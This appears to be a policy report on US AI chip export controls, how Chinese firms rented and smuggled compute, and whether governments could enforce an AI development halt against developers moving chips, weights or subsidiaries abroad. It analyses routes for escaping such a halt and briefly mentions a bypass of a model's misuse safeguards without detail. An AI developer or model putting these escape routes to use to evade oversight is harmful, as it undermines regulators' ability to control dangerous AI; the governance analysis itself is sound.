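In October 2022 the United States stopped companies from selling advanced AI chips to China without a licence. Chinese AI companies got around the restriction by renting chips in other countries, which was mostly legal until November 2026, and by using chips smuggled into China. By one estimate, these two routes supplied about half of their computing power. This episode is the closest precedent for a partial shutdown, because a government restricted AI compute itself and the affected companies looked for it abroad.

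### From controlling chips to controlling customers

Each American rule blocked one way for Chinese companies to get computing power but left another open. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, aimed its October 2022 rule at advanced chips, the computers that contain them and the equipment for making them. Among chips, it covered only those that were both powerful and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia therefore designed the A800 and H800 for China, with nearly the same arithmetic performance as its best chips but slower links. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimates in *How Much Compute Does China Have?* that Chinese customers bought about 237,500 of them in a year.

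A second rule, which took effect in November 2023, tightened the performance limits and stopped sales of both chips. According to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, it also required a licence to sell controlled chips anywhere in the world to a company headquartered in China or certain other countries. A Chinese company could no longer buy such chips for its own data centre in Malaysia, but a Malaysian or Singaporean company could buy them and rent them to Chinese customers. Grunewald (2026) explains in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that this was generally legal as long as neither the chips' owner nor its ultimate parent was headquartered in China.

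The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, would have narrowed this gap by limiting how many chips most countries could import. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025) put the limit for each middle-tier country at the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s between 2025 and 2027, or up to twice that if the country adopted American chip controls. American cloud companies could build beyond the limit if they passed a government check. The rule's text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, also controlled exports of the unpublished weights of certain advanced models.

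The government never enforced the Diffusion Rule. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would drop the rule and write another, but a year later it had not done so, as the lawyers Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026) noted in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*. Meanwhile Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rented chips to Alibaba and other Chinese firms, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, nearly three times the number of H100s that the Diffusion Rule would have allowed a whole country over three years.

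The announcement also confused exporters, who asked whether the 2023 rule on Chinese-owned companies still applied outside China. On 31 May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) published guidance confirming that it did. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, the requirement had been in force since November 2023, so the guidance clarified the rule without adding a restriction. Renting stayed legal, and genuine data centre operators could keep using the chips they already had until further notice.

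The United States had by then relaxed its limits on direct sales. In December 2025 it allowed Nvidia to sell the H200, a more powerful chip than any the company had designed for China. The following month, a rule in the Federal Register (2026) capped a chip's total shipments to China at half its US shipments and required buyers to keep out unauthorised remote users. But Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by November 2026.

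### How much computing power Chinese companies rented

ChinaTalk counted the compute available to Chinese companies from every source. It measured chips in H100-equivalents, which means that a chip with twice the H100's peak speed counts as two:

| Source of compute | Estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | 36% |
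| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | 32% |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 | 16% |
| Total | About 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | 100% |

The figure for renting is the least certain. ChinaTalk listed the overseas sites that Chinese companies were known to use, gave each a range of possible sizes, and multiplied the result to allow for sites nobody had found. The largest uncertainty was over a cluster that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, uses with the American company Oracle in the Malaysian state of Johor. A colleague separately estimated how much compute China would need to train and run its models, and also got about 2.8 million. This supports the total but not the division between sources. King (2026) notes in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* that cloud companies could settle the matter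 from their own records but do not publish them.

In December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips through a Japanese cloud provider, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Each B200 does about as much as 2.5 H100s, so the contract covers the equivalent of roughly 37,500 H100s. Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's new data-centre capacity for five to seven years. *US Money and Nvidia Chips Built China's AI Hub in Southeast Asia* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a New York Times analysis, which found that at least 29 of the 85 large data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand belonged to companies with Chinese customers or some Chinese ownership. American investors had put nearly $7.5 billion into companies with such ties.

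Nobody has published a good estimate of how much Chinese training takes place abroad. Rented chips seem more useful for large training runs than ChinaTalk suggested. It doubted their usefulness because of the delay in sending data over long distances, but Epoch AI and Brookings both treat distance as a small obstacle, and the Carnegie Endowment reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models in Southeast Asia. Chinese engineers also flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of training data and planned to take the finished models home, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Fortune (2025). A reader of the ChinaTalk article suggested that Chinese restrictions on exporting user data were a more likely obstacle than distance.

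### Three estimates of smuggling

Smugglers publish no accounts, so each estimate of smuggled chips starts from the traces they leave:

| Estimate | Period | Central figure | Range | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand | Simulation that extrapolates from reported cases |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000–1.6 million | Two simulations, one of chips leaving legal supply chains and one of chips on sale in China |
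| SemiAnalysis | To November 2026 | More than 1.5 gigawatts of chips | None published | Commercial database of where chips are made and where they go |

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimates in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that smuggled chips provided between 1% and 40% of the training compute that China acquired in 2024, with a median estimate of 10%.

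The first simulation in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) started from indictments and press investigations, which together alleged that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents had gone missing or been diverted. Epoch AI thought investigators could have detected between 10% and 80% of the chips. Before any discount for false allegations and for chips that never reached China, the total would be 375,000 at the 80% detection rate and 3 million at 10%. The second simulation multiplied the number of sellers in China by the volume each handled. It gave a median of about 700,000, compared with 530,000 for the first. The second simulation borrowed much of its design from CNAS, so the agreement between the two is less reassuring than it looks.

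The chip research firm SemiAnalysis gives the highest figure, 1.5 gigawatts, in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026). This covers only restricted chips and excludes those that Nvidia designed for China. *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause*, from Tom's Hardware, converts the figure into as many as 1.5 million chips by assuming one kilowatt per chip. At 1.3 kilowatts per chip, as at the Colossus 1 site, the total would be about 1.15 million. That is well above Epoch AI's median but within its range, and it covers most of an additional year.

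Public trade statistics suggest that restricted chips are being smuggled into China. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) report in *No Red Flags* that China records importing 75 times as many servers from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan records exporting to China. China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it shipped them, so the gap proves only that servers passed through third countries, which is legal for many ordinary servers. Prices are better evidence of smuggling, because servers that reached China through Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000, far too much for ordinary machines. Epoch AI reached a lower figure with a similar method. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, which is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

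All these totals include disputed cases. When Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025, it could not find about 50,000 of the company's chips. Nvidia later said it had located substantially all of them, and Megaspeed denies smuggling any. Those chips made up almost 40% of the compute in Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions, although Epoch's simulation allowed for none of them having reached China. If they stayed in Southeast Asia, they would count as rented rather than smuggled, since Megaspeed's customers were largely Chinese. The distinction matters little to a government that wants to know how much compute a restricted company can use.

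### The rule of November 2026

On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department announced a rule, effective three days later, that applied to users of AI chips as well as buyers. Suppliers now need a licence for any data centre, anywhere, that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get one. Exporters also need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the company is American and files monthly reports.

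The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the measure that American export rules use. That equals about 760 H100s at Rhodium Group's conversion rate. A developer with 760 H100s would need about 52 years to complete the training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations in the earlier examples. The same chips would fill 95 of the cabinets described there and could answer about 9,500 people at once, so the rule restricts large training runs much more than the use of finished models. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese laboratories to train at home and run their models abroad, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

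The rule's worldwide scope matters because companies can move work from one host country to another, as depositors moved their money after 2009. If Washington had restricted only the five named countries, Chinese companies could have rented more computing power in Japan, where Tencent was already renting it. The rule also formally abolished the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights.

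The United States took three years to close the gap left by the 2023 rule, although officials knew about it. Nvidia lobbied for looser controls, and parts of the government disagreed. The bureau's announcement said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the new rule. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* reports that Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, took this as evidence that the Commerce Department had "resisted publishing this rule to the bitter end". The White House acted only after a scandal over Nvidia's ties to Megaspeed had forced the company's chief executive to step down temporarily. A data centre typically takes less than three years to build, so an AI halt with a similar gap could lose much of its effect before anyone closed the gap.

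### First effects

Chinese companies started looking for overseas capacity before the rule appeared. Reuters reported on 12 November that a major Chinese cloud provider had discussed securing chips overseas, that other companies had approached data centre operators, and that smaller laboratories were considering doing the same in Southeast Asia. Its report relied on three unnamed people, according to Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026). There may have been a similar rush before the Diffusion Rule. In March 2025, two months before companies had to comply with it, Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computers to Malaysia, up 366% on a year earlier, according to public statistics reported by Tom's Hardware. A government that debated a halt in public for months would give companies time to do the same.

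Nvidia had also begun to restrict renting. In early November it reportedly told partner cloud companies that at least 51% of their business had to come from outside China. Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, describes this as a share of revenue.

After the rule took effect, suppliers and lenders reacted faster than it required. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies had delayed or cancelled. At the price per chip in Tencent's Japanese contract, that would pay for about 157,000 B200s, or nearly 400,000 H100-equivalents. This estimate is rough because contracts differ in length and delayed deals may still go ahead. Nanos and colleagues cite press reports that Nvidia told manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, that Dell and Supermicro could not deliver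 servers customers had already ordered, and that banks had paused loans.

Two price changes also suggest that the restrictions were having an effect. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported that the black-market price of a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips surged to $2.8 million in early November. The price of renting a B300 fell by 7% between the end of October and late November, from $7.72 an hour to $7.19, according to figures in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If the restrictions cut Chinese customers off from overseas chips, chips should become more expensive for those customers and cheaper elsewhere. However, prices over a few weeks could also have moved for other reasons.

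The most direct evidence of lost time comes from unnamed people discussing two Chinese laboratories. Moonshot, which develops the Kimi models, usually leaves about six months between major releases. The Business Times reports that Moonshot expects this gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. That had not happened by early December, because existing hosts have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. Z.AI had planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November, and the new restrictions could delay it until 2027. But the model was already late, partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation, which is training a model on a stronger model's answers.

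If the time between releases is inversely proportional to compute, the doubling Moonshot expects would mean that roughly half of its compute is abroad. A company with 36% of its compute abroad, ChinaTalk's estimate for China as a whole, would go from six months between releases to a little over nine. Moonshot may depend on foreign chips more than most. Its staff may also have been thinking of other problems, such as the time it takes to adapt software to Chinese chips.

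### How host countries responded

Southeast Asian governments wanted the investment, and none set out to shelter Chinese companies from American rules. American cloud companies alone were investing more than $21 billion in AI infrastructure in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, according to the Carnegie Endowment. These countries needed both Chinese customers and American chips, and when they had to choose, they mostly gave way to the United States.

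Malaysia changed course repeatedly under pressure. In March 2025, after Washington asked it to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, it set up a task force to tighten its rules (Fortune, 2025). Three months later it was checking whether Chinese companies were using Malaysian servers to get round the controls. In November 2026 it planned to alert data centres to companies on American blacklists. Singapore charged three people with fraud in a case involving $390 million of servers. One of them, the head of a cloud company, has pleaded not guilty.

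The new rule gives Washington more to threaten hosts with. According to Stan, the penalties for countries that tolerate evasion could include import restrictions, further licence requirements and the blacklisting of companies. Some data centres in Asia have already started looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones. Adjusting to a US-only AI halt would be harder, because there would be no American developers to take over the space. A host that turned away a banned project might have nobody to rent to, and so more reason to resist US pressure.

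### Whether the controls leaked or worked

On one reading, the controls let through a lot of computing power. ChinaTalk estimates that smuggled and rented chips together came to about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, slightly more than all the chips China made or imported legally. Grunewald similarly estimates that the two routes supplied almost half of China's AI compute. Chinese laboratories also kept producing strong models. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) place China at the frontier of the global race and cite GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 as the latest examples.

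On the other reading, the controls leave these laboratories with much less compute, which delays their work. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit*, a reporter's account of visits to Chinese AI companies, found that compute shortages were holding them back, and cited an estimate that OpenAI alone has about as much compute as the entire Chinese industry. The figures above roughly agree, since ChinaTalk's total for China is 1.8 million H100-equivalents without rented chips, and Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI is 1.7 million. Chinese companies' share of the compute owned by companies worldwide has also fallen over time, according to Epoch AI.

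Both readings can be true, because they use different baselines. The first compares the leak with the compute China has, and the second compares the compute China has with what it would have had without the controls. Nobody knows that last figure, which is needed to combine the two readings. If Chinese companies would have had 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total, the controls opened a gap of 3.6 million, since the companies made or legally imported 1.4 million. Smuggling and renting filled 41% of that gap. If they would have had only 3 million, the gap was 1.6 million and the two routes filled 90%. Both calculations are too simple, because the controls encouraged China to make more chips of its own, and Chinese companies would have rented some foreign machines anyway to serve foreign customers. China also limited imports of Nvidia's H20 chip in 2025, so the American controls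 did not cause the whole shortage.

The evidence for the second reading is stronger on compute than on results. DeepSeek's R1 matched OpenAI's o1 within about four months, when Chinese laboratories had already been under controls for over two years. They made up for some of the missing chips with better methods and, according to people who spoke to The Business Times, with distillation. A US-only halt would make distillation less useful, because American companies would stop releasing stronger models to learn from. The controls probably delayed Chinese developers by months rather than years. Release dates in 2027 should give a better measure of the delay, since the largest legal route will by then be closed or nearly closed.

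### Where the comparison breaks down

The American government wanted to stay ahead of a rival, and it encouraged its own companies to build as fast as they could. Smuggling mattered less as long as American compute grew faster. Epoch AI's central estimate was that smuggled chips made up only about 3% of the world's compute, which a country far in the lead can tolerate. Under a halt, the same chips would be far more dangerous. If someone gathered 660,000 H100-equivalents in one place, they could finish the training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations in about three weeks. But the chips went to many separate buyers, and a haven would have to collect them.

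Because the United States kept building, factories also produced more chips every year, and smugglers and rental companies could draw on that growing supply. A coalition that controlled chips and cut production would leave them far fewer. It would also include China, the main destination for smuggled chips so far. Trade in controlled chips is legal inside China, which makes smuggling there easier than it would be in a country whose police were looking for them.

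Chinese laboratories needed only compute from abroad. Their government supported their work, their staff stayed in China, and the country had plenty of buildings. Everlyn and colleagues estimate that China will have more than 24 gigawatts of data centre capacity of all kinds at the end of 2026, compared with 56 in the United States. A developer fleeing a halt would have to replace its legal home, staff and buildings as well as its chips. The Chinese experience is therefore good evidence about using compute remotely but almost none about whether a whole company would emigrate.

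The export controls help show how AI work might move abroad after each kind of halt. After an EU-only halt, the EU could not press foreign hosts as Washington pressed Malaysia, because it would not control their supply of chips. After a US-only halt, Washington could use the November rule as a model for stopping American developers from renting computing power abroad, if it wrote the rule to cover them. The rule has less power over machines that contain no American technology, and Chinese-made chips already supply about a third of China's compute.

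## Legal analysis: how far a halting state can follow a company abroad

The American rule of November 2026 applies to data centres in Malaysia and Japan because they depend on chips that the United States controls. Control of goods is one of several grounds on which a halting state could claim authority over AI work abroad. The United States could probably use these grounds to stop a leading developer from moving its chips and money to another country, but it would struggle to stop a copy of the model from leaving. The EU could keep a banned model off its own market, but it has little power over anyone who trains one elsewhere.

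### Grounds for a claim

Under international law, a state may forbid conduct abroad if it has a recognised connection to that conduct, but its police cannot act in another country without that country's consent. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) describes the main connections. The territorial principle covers conduct inside a state and conduct elsewhere that has substantial effects inside it. The nationality principle covers a state's citizens and companies wherever they act. American export controls depend on the more disputed claim that the United States may decide who receives American goods and technology even after they have left the country. The controls also cover many chips that foreign factories make with American equipment or software.

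Each ground would cover different AI work, and a company would have a different way out:

| Ground | What a halting state could forbid | How a company could escape |
|---|---|---|
| Territory | Training in a data centre inside the state | Train elsewhere |
| Effects at home | Offering a foreign model to the state's residents | Leave that market |
| Nationality | Training anywhere by the state's citizens and companies | Change nationality, or sell the project to foreigners |
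| Origin of goods | Use of controlled chips at any site | Find chips that contain no controlled technology |

A well-founded rule can still be hard to enforce. Most extradition treaties apply only to conduct that is a crime in both countries, so a haven where training is legal would have no duty to hand over an engineer who trains a model there. The halting state would have to wait for the engineer to come home, as Jay Cohen did from Antigua, or act against money and property within its reach. It therefore has the most power over companies with substantial assets in the country, and the leading AI companies keep most of theirs in the United States.

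### Why leaving the United States would be hard

Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* makes the most detailed case that the American government could stop AI companies from leaving. Redwood Research, an AI safety group in California, considers companies that might leave for several reasons, including federal rules meant to prevent a catastrophe, and assumes they want to escape American pressure completely. To do so, a company would have to take its chips, staff, money and intellectual property with it, because renting an Amazon data centre in another country would not be enough.

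The president can change the list of export-controlled goods without asking Congress, and taking a controlled chip across the border counts as an export even if nobody sells it. A developer would therefore need a licence to ship its own servers to its own building in Norway, and the US government could refuse to grant one.

The president could also use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) to freeze property, or stop transactions, in which a foreign country or national has an interest. The president would first have to determine that the country faces an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. A company could hardly move without dealing with foreign landlords, power companies and banks, so this law would apply even if the company left every chip behind. Breaking either law could lead to prison.

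The same penalties would apply to anyone in the United States who helped. Cloud providers, shipping firms and advisers would have to refuse the work, and so would almost every large international bank, because these banks also do business in America. FATCA also relied on foreign banks' need for access to the US market. Redwood Research expects that a company without a large international bank would struggle even to pay its employees.

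Secrecy would not help, because hundreds or thousands of staff would have to know the plan. Smugglers often move a few thousand chips at a time, whereas a leading developer would need to move millions. Individuals could emigrate with their own savings, but Redwood Research argues that without the company's chips and weights they would fall behind the American rivals they left.

Finally, Redwood Research expects politicians to use these powers. It compares an AI company's departure to the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin announcing a move to Canada. Both major US parties treat the lead in AI as a matter of national security, and the United States has pressured allies before, for instance by using sanctions to make European companies stop trading with Iran. Redwood Research concludes that AI companies cannot credibly threaten to leave to prevent regulation. If that is right, lawmakers could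 give less weight to warnings that a domestic halt would drive the companies out.

The argument is strongest on chips, since American controls cover both new chips and those a company already has. It is weaker on model weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that IEEPA does not allow controls on "informational materials", and a company could argue that a file of numbers qualifies. Redwood Research replies that a transfer would be detectable, since a powerful model would appear abroad without a long training run behind it. The risk of detection might deter executives who have homes and shares in America. But the government would learn of the transfer only after the copy had left, and perhaps never if the new owners used it privately.

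Redwood Research's point about falling behind rivals has the same weakness under a halt as Leicht's, because the rivals would have stopped too.

### The order that withdrew two models

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export law against an AI model for the first time, by sending Anthropic an "is informed" letter. This kind of letter tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. It takes effect at once and requires no public rulemaking. The department had sent such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

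This letter required a licence before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, could access Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. The company could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone within hours. The government was worried about a method of bypassing Fable's safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Anthropic replied that the method had exposed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find.

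*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes the two legal grounds the letter cited. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The department's regulations also let it require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these grounds against all foreigners.

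The main doubt is whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the Commerce Department advised companies that remote use of software is not an export if the user never receives the technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that lawmakers thought the department lacked this power. The government could argue that remote use does transfer technology, since a rival can copy a model's abilities by training on its replies. This argument is unconvincing, according to Harvard Law Review, because the rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States exempt the machine-readable version of a program, even though a skilled engineer can slowly work out the source code from it.

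The law is clearer on weights. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), Rozenshtein calls them the cleanest fit for export controls, because whoever receives them has the technology itself. A US-only halt would depend more on controlling exports of weights than on controlling remote use. The department would need only one letter to forbid a developer to send its weights to a foreign subsidiary. But export rules generally exempt software that its owner has published, so they would help little once a developer had put its weights on the public internet.

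The order did not last long. On 26 June the department exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the restriction on Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on procedures for future models (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the option to reimpose the controls.

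No court has decided whether the order was lawful. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. In a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), members of Congress asked whether the department would conduct the public rulemaking and interagency review that they said the 2018 act requires for a general control. The head of the export control bureau later told a House committee that the order had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to, according to S&P Global (2026).

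The order shows how quickly a government can take a leading model off the market without a new law. It is weaker evidence about a company determined to escape, because Anthropic obeyed the order despite disagreeing with it, and its headquarters and executives were in the United States. The order may also have made foreign havens more likely in the long run. Some European politicians called the order a "kill switch" and said the EU needed its own AI.

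### Whether the courts would intervene

A company that the government stopped from leaving could sue, and Anthropic has already won a suit against the government over other measures. In late February and early March 2026, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled the company a supply chain risk and told federal agencies to stop using its products. They also barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even outside military work. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that the judge suspended some of the measures during the case and ruled against them in August. In the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), the judge called the government's record of its reasons "slim". A separate, narrower case was still before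 an appeals court in Washington.

The final ruling took about six months, but a temporary one could be enough for a company that wanted to leave. If a judge suspended a ban on exporting weights for even a day, the company could lawfully send a copy abroad, and a government victory on appeal would not bring it back. A halting state would therefore need to win the first hearing on its weights rule. It could recover from a temporary defeat on chips, because they would take weeks to pack and ship, which would give the government time to ask a higher court to restore the ban.

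A halt passed by Congress would be safer in court than one officials put together from older laws. Just Security, writing about the June executive order on voluntary model testing, argued that courts would quickly block a compulsory permit system that lacked plausible backing in statute. The data centre bill described earlier would write its chip export ban into statute. Companies could still claim that a ban on sharing weights violates their right to free speech, and judges might take that claim more seriously than an objection to a ban on shipping servers.

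### Leaving slowly

Redwood Research devotes only a few lines to gradual departure. It expects that this would also provoke the government and still leave a company tied to American banks and cloud providers. Gradual departure deserves more attention because its early steps look like ordinary business. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle already have data centres in other countries. Years before any halt, a developer could put each new site in a foreign subsidiary, hire local engineers and keep working copies of its models there.

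Few American rules limit a company's ability to move AI abroad. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have made companies keep at least half of their compute in the United States, whereas the November 2026 rule exempts American companies from some of its licence requirements.

As long as the parent company is American, a halt could still bind it and make it responsible for its subsidiaries. The chip rule of 2023 already works this way for companies with Chinese parents. To escape the halt, the developer would have to sell the subsidiary to foreigners or move the parent abroad. Either move would be visible, and the president could probably block it under IEEPA. But if the subsidiary's managers refused to shut down and the host government supported them, the United States could punish the parent but could not stop the machines, which would leave it in a much weaker position than if the chips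 were still in Indiana.

President Trump has proposed a tax that would make slow relocation harder. At a press conference on 20 November 2026, he said American companies that build AI data centres in other countries would face a "tremendous tax". Some of his words suggested a ban, but he also said, "If they do that, they can" (Mollman, 2026, *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*). He mentioned a project in Finland without naming the company. Google had announced a €13 billion investment in four Finnish sites in September (Stan, 2026, *Trump says he will tax US companies that build data centres abroad*).

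The proposal had no legal force. Trump said he had not yet told his officials, and none of the White House's releases that day set out a policy. Inquisitr's *Trump threatens 'tremendous tax' on companies building data centers abroad* (2026) notes that he named no legal authority for the tax. No order or bill appears to have followed by early December.

A new tax on foreign data centres would normally need an act of Congress, and IEEPA is a doubtful substitute. Redwood Research argues that a recent court ruling against Trump's tariffs does not prevent the president from blocking a company's departure, because tariffs are taxes and a block is an outright restriction. By the same reasoning, the ruling would count against using IEEPA to impose the tax. The government would be on firmer legal ground if it refused export licences for the advanced chips the company wanted to send to its new site.

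### A government that prefers not to act

Trump wanted to keep data centres at home because of competition with China. "We want them to build it here," he said (Daly and Cooper, 2026, *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries*). Most of the political will that Redwood Research describes also comes from the wish to stay ahead, and a US-only halt would give up part of that lead. A government that halted AI for fear of a catastrophe would have a different and perhaps stronger reason to stop companies from leaving, since a dangerous project would be no safer abroad.

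The risk is greater if Congress passes a halt that the president dislikes. The executive branch controls both export licences and the use of IEEPA, so a president who wanted the industry to survive could approve the licences and leave IEEPA unused. Officials might reason that an American company in Abu Dhabi is better than no American company. Even when the government wanted to slow Chinese companies down, it took three years to close the gap that let them rent chips.

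Congress could reduce this discretion by banning the exports itself, as the data centre bill would. But American courts rarely force the executive branch to prosecute anyone. Redwood Research therefore makes a better case that the government could stop a company from leaving than that every administration would do so.

### Foreign sites with American operators

A halting state may not need to stop every move if it can control what its own companies do abroad. The firm that operates a data centre decides who may use the machines and keeps records of its customers. If the operator is American, the United States can order it to turn a customer away, wherever the data centre is.

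Richardson and colleagues estimated how many foreign data centres this would cover. They searched for projects in 193 countries and found 775 in 123 of them, worth $360 billion. The list runs to the third quarter of 2024 and includes plans as well as working sites. For each project they recorded who operated it, then weighted the results by the size of the investment as a rough measure of computing power:

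| Operator of data centres outside the United States | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| American company | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese company | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Company from the host country | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign company | 12% | About 0% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American companies operate relatively few of these sites, but theirs are much larger. Richardson and colleagues combined the 48% with an estimate that the United States has 54% of the world's data centre capacity, and concluded that the American government may have a legal claim to about 76% of the total (54% + 48% of the other 46%).

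The estimate is rough. Chinese projects are hard to find, which makes the American share look too large, but many of the projects with no known operator may have an American one. Among projects with a known operator, American companies accounted for about three-quarters of the investment. Some planned sites may never open, and the list ends before most of the recent growth in AI data centres.

For AI chips alone, Epoch AI's newer figures put 72% of the world's AI compute in the United States and 18% outside both it and China. If American companies operate 56% of that 18% and nothing in China, the United States could claim authority over about 82% of the total. A US-only halt that bound American operators abroad would then leave 18% of AI compute outside its control instead of 28%. In the earlier worked example, the outsiders would need about 17 months to finish the dangerous training run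 instead of 11, if algorithms did not improve. If China joined the halt, binding American operators abroad would reduce the uncovered share from 18% to about 8% and increase the time needed from 17 months to 38.

These gains depend on the host countries. Richardson and colleagues stress that several governments may claim authority over the same site, and that a claim does not guarantee control. A host could forbid the operator to obey American orders, or seize the machines and hire people to run them. Operators could also sell their foreign sites to local companies before a halt began. Richardson and colleagues expect that the United States would have to negotiate with hosts, as it has over access to data that American companies store abroad. Some large markets are mostly beyond this power over operators. In countries such as India, Taiwan, South Korea and South Africa, they found over $10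 billion of projects with no identifiable American or Chinese operator. Chip controls could still affect these sites, since every AI project whose chips they could identify used American designs.

### What the EU could do alone

The EU has strong legal power over what companies sell in Europe. Its AI Act of 2024 applies to anyone who puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. It also covers some foreign systems whose output is used in the EU. In a halt, the EU could use the same approach to ban from its market a model that an American company trained in Texas and runs in Indiana. Regulators could fine the company's European subsidiary, seize its European revenue and order internet providers to block the service. Italy's experience with ChatGPT suggests that this would stop many ordinary users, but not determined ones.

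The EU's AI Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so it does not cover a company that trains in Texas and sells nothing in Europe. The EU could pass a stricter law on the grounds that a dangerous model threatens Europeans wherever it is. But that claim could be challenged because the harm would not yet have happened, and American courts would be very unlikely to enforce such a law against an American company doing something legal at home.

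The EU could also forbid its citizens and companies from training banned models anywhere. A French engineer who took a job training one in California would then risk arrest on returning to France, but American authorities would have no reason to extradite someone for work that is legal in the United States. Such a law might persuade engineers with families or property in Europe to stay out of banned projects, but it would do little to slow American developers, who could hire other people.

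The EU also could not copy the American approach of working through data centre operators. Measured by investment, companies that were neither American, Chinese nor local operated almost none of the data centres in the registry. This group includes large European firms such as Orange and OVH when they work outside their home countries. American companies operate many data centres within Europe, which the EU could inspect or close because they are on its territory, but these data centres hold only a small part of the world's AI compute.

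The EU's remaining option is the wider sales ban described earlier, which would penalize companies in the European market for what they do elsewhere. An American company would probably ask Washington for help, as American groups did over the global minimum tax, before it gave up a training run. Unless the EU used ASML's machines as leverage, it would have little effect on which models companies build, though it could decide which ones they offer to Europeans.

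## Treaty designs for dealing with states that stay outside

A group of states could pool powers that are divided among them, such as control over access to the EU's customers, American chip designs and Taiwanese factories. A treaty could set out what these states owe one another and how they treat other states. No such treaty was in force by December 2026, but researchers have described what one might contain.

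### The draft agreement

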